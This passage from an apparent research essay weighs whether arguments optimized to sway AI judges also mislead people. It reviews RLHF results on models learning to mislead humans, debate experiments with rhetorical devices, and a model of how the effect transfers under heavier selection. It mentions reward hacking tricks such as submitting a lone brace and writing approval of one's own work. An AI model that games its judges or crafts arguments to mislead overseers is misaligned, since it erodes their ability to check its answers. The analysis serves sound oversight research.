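Rewarding true correctness instead had much less effect on how often people accepted wrong answers. It didn't make the reading model's explanations convincing, and people often said they were unsure. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a similar tension in school math between how well a model performs and how easily others can judge its solutions, and proposes a training method to reduce it.

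### Doubts about the training result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They argued that the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the critique, Wen says the setup was realistic.

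The original paper's summary of the training data lists the question and the possible answers as the reading model's input, but not the passage. The first preference model's input doesn't include the passage either. If the summary is accurate, the reading model had little chance of becoming more accurate by reading better, and the preference model couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. However, the reading model did become more accurate when the reward was true correctness, so it had some room to improve.

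The bugs don't change how people responded to the texts, but they make it doubtful that ordinary training would produce such texts. I would therefore give the result much more weight as evidence that people can be fooled this way than as a forecast of what happens to commercial chatbots.

### Detective debates that had swayed a model

The newest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who wrote debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In a debate about a stolen necklace, for example, one side pointed to carpet marks that matched a guest's high heels, and the other pointed to a colonel's large coat pockets.

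Liu and colleagues produced 68 debates. Four were plain, and the other 64 gave one side a rhetorical device. The devices were jargon, length, a fallacy (such as a straw man or a false dilemma), and anchoring, in which a side organized its later speeches around a fact from its opening.

Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged every debate. Liu and colleagues compared each model's verdict on the plain version with its verdict on the version containing the device. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest. This selection was light, since only one of the six models had to move.

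Each of 369 people then judged one debate. Their verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The table compares this with the six models' average shift, calculated from Liu and colleagues' published verdicts.

| Device | Shift in models' verdicts | Shift in people's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 26 points | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | 27 points | 9.2 points |
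| Jargon | 24 points | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | 24 points | 7.1 points |
| All devices | 25 points | 8.6 points |

Length and anchoring had the largest effects on both people and models, but the differences between effects are far too small to show that people and models share a ranking. None of the four effects on people was statistically significant by itself, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that these four effects differed from each other.

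The selection of debates inflated the models' 25-point shift, so the ratio of 8.6 to 25 doesn't show that a third of the effect transfers to people. Every debate had to move at least one model in six, which guaranteed the models a shift of about 17 points even if the device did nothing and the verdict had changed by chance. People's verdicts played no part in the selection, so their shift isn't inflated in the same way.

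In the experiment, texts that had swayed at least one model also swayed people. To measure how much the selection contributed, Liu and colleagues would also have needed to show people debates that had not been selected this way. If those debates had shifted people's verdicts by 8 points, the selection would have added almost nothing, and people would be responding to length, jargon and the other devices. A shift of 2 points would have meant that most of the effect came from choosing texts that sway models.

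### Whether people and models moved on the same debates

The released data include each participant's verdict, so someone could compare people and models debate by debate. The comparison would be very noisy because only about five people read each debate with a device. With five readers, the share choosing a given side has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, much larger than the average shift of 8.6 points. Even if the same debates swayed both people and models, the measured correlation might be weak.

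In a rougher comparison, using published averages for the four plain debates, people were right 51% of the time and the models 54%, but people and models tended to fail on different stories.

| Plain debates | People right | Models right |
|---|---|---|
| Two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first | 75% | 42% |
| Two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke second | 32% | 67% |

People chose the first speaker about 70% of the time in both pairs of stories, while the models leaned towards the second. Liu and colleagues attribute people's preference to speaking order, but the order was the same in every version of a story, so the facts of the stories could also explain it. Four stories are too few to show how often people and models differ in general, but here too they were similarly accurate and made different errors.

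The effect of the devices on people may also depend on which speaker uses them. People chose the first speaker in 71% of the plain debates, 67% of the debates in which the first speaker used a device and 50% of those in which the second speaker did. All of the net shift therefore came from devices used by the second speaker. This might be chance, since only 72 people judged the plain debates, or devices might work better for the side that speaks last.

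Only 30% of people could say afterwards which side had used a device, and they were less likely than the others to have chosen that side (48% against 63%). Recognizing the device may have protected them, but they named the side after giving their verdict, so some may just have been readier to find fault with the side they had rejected. People familiar with the device were no less likely to side with the debater who used it.

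In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the most confident people were right less than half the time. By contrast, when Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts held with less than 75% confidence, the remaining 65% were 94% accurate. Khan and colleagues' judges had training and verified quotations, while Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspects whom readers of the original stories found most suspicious. So asking overseers to flag the verdicts they doubt may help when they have good evidence, but not when the misleading side has the more obvious clues.

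### What each study compared

Only Wen and colleagues made the comparison needed to measure transfer, between the same writer's arguments with and without the optimization.

| Study | How hard the optimization was | What people saw for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Best of about 18 sentences | No sentence, or one chosen by a person |
| Khan and colleagues | Best of 16 for each speech | The question alone, or weaker debaters |
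| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on thousands of problems | The same model before training |
| Liu and colleagues | Regenerated until at least one of six models moved | Debates without the device |

Critics dispute the training setup of the best-designed comparison. The other three studies suggest that some text that sways models very likely also sways people. They don't establish whether text selected for its effect on a model misleads people more than ordinary persuasive writing does.

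### Will stronger optimization transfer more or less?

Optimizing arguments to sway a model can produce ones that sway almost anyone or ones that exploit flaws peculiar to that model, depending on how strong the optimization is.

Suppose a model's scores for arguments and the arguments' persuasiveness to people both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r. If the argument the model scores highest out of N candidates is m standard deviations above the average score, its expected persuasiveness to people is r × m standard deviations above average. When r is between 0 and 1, a larger N raises the selected argument's expected persuasiveness to people, but by fewer standard deviations than it raises the model's score.

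Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 also contains a trick, such as a stray symbol, that always gets the model's top score but seems absurd to people. The table uses a correlation of 0.5.

| Candidates | Gain with the model | Gain with people, without the trick | Chance that a candidate has the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | over 99.9% |

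When the argument is selected from 16 candidates, people nearly always find it more persuasive than average too, but when it is selected from 10,000, it nearly always uses the trick and fools only the model. A test with 16 candidates could therefore show substantial transfer to people and still poorly predict the results of much heavier selection.

Several results support the idea that arguments that sway models increasingly sway people too. The sentences that moved BERT most also tended to move people most, and the debater that did best before model judges was also the most persuasive to people. The training result is the strongest support if it holds up, because many steps of training made wrong answers considerably more convincing to people. In Zhou's study, training against a panel of judges produced errors that fooled another model more often, which points the same way, but the study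 didn't include people.

The evidence for drift includes the exam sentences that worked on BERT but meant nothing to people. Khan and colleagues also found signs of drift between two closely related models. A GPT-4-Turbo judge's accuracy improved less with increased selection when GPT-4-Base selected the arguments than when GPT-4-Turbo did. They attributed this to the two models' different preferences. If arguments selected for one version of GPT-4 lose some of their effect on another, they may well lose more on people. Two tricks that solvers learned in training against model judges, writing approval of their own work and submitting a lone brace, would probably also fail on people.

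Whether the arguments also sway people probably depends as much on the kind of judge as on the amount of optimization. The preference models that Wen and colleagues used were trained on human verdicts, so they were more likely to share people's weaknesses. If a small judge accepts a stray brace, a model trained against it can easily learn to produce the brace instead of learning to persuade, whereas a stronger judge would not reward the brace.

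Developers may also unintentionally make transfer more likely. If a model starts writing absurd things to please its judge, someone who reads the outputs will notice and fix the judge, but nobody will fix a weakness if they also find the resulting answers convincing. Repeated fixes would therefore remove the tricks that fool only models and leave the ones that fool both models and people. Wen and colleagues raise a related concern that developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled into thinking it has improved.

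I therefore expect arguments that sway models to sway people more often when they come from commercial training, where people look at the outputs and judges keep improving, than when they come from heavy search against a fixed, weak judge. No experiment has tested this with people.

A good test would show people arguments for the same wrong answers, with each argument selected from 1, 16 or 1,000 candidates, and do the same for right answers. It would have to be larger than any of these studies. If people accept about half of the wrong answers when the arguments are unselected, it would need about 390 independent verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise, and almost 1,600 to detect a 5-point rise.
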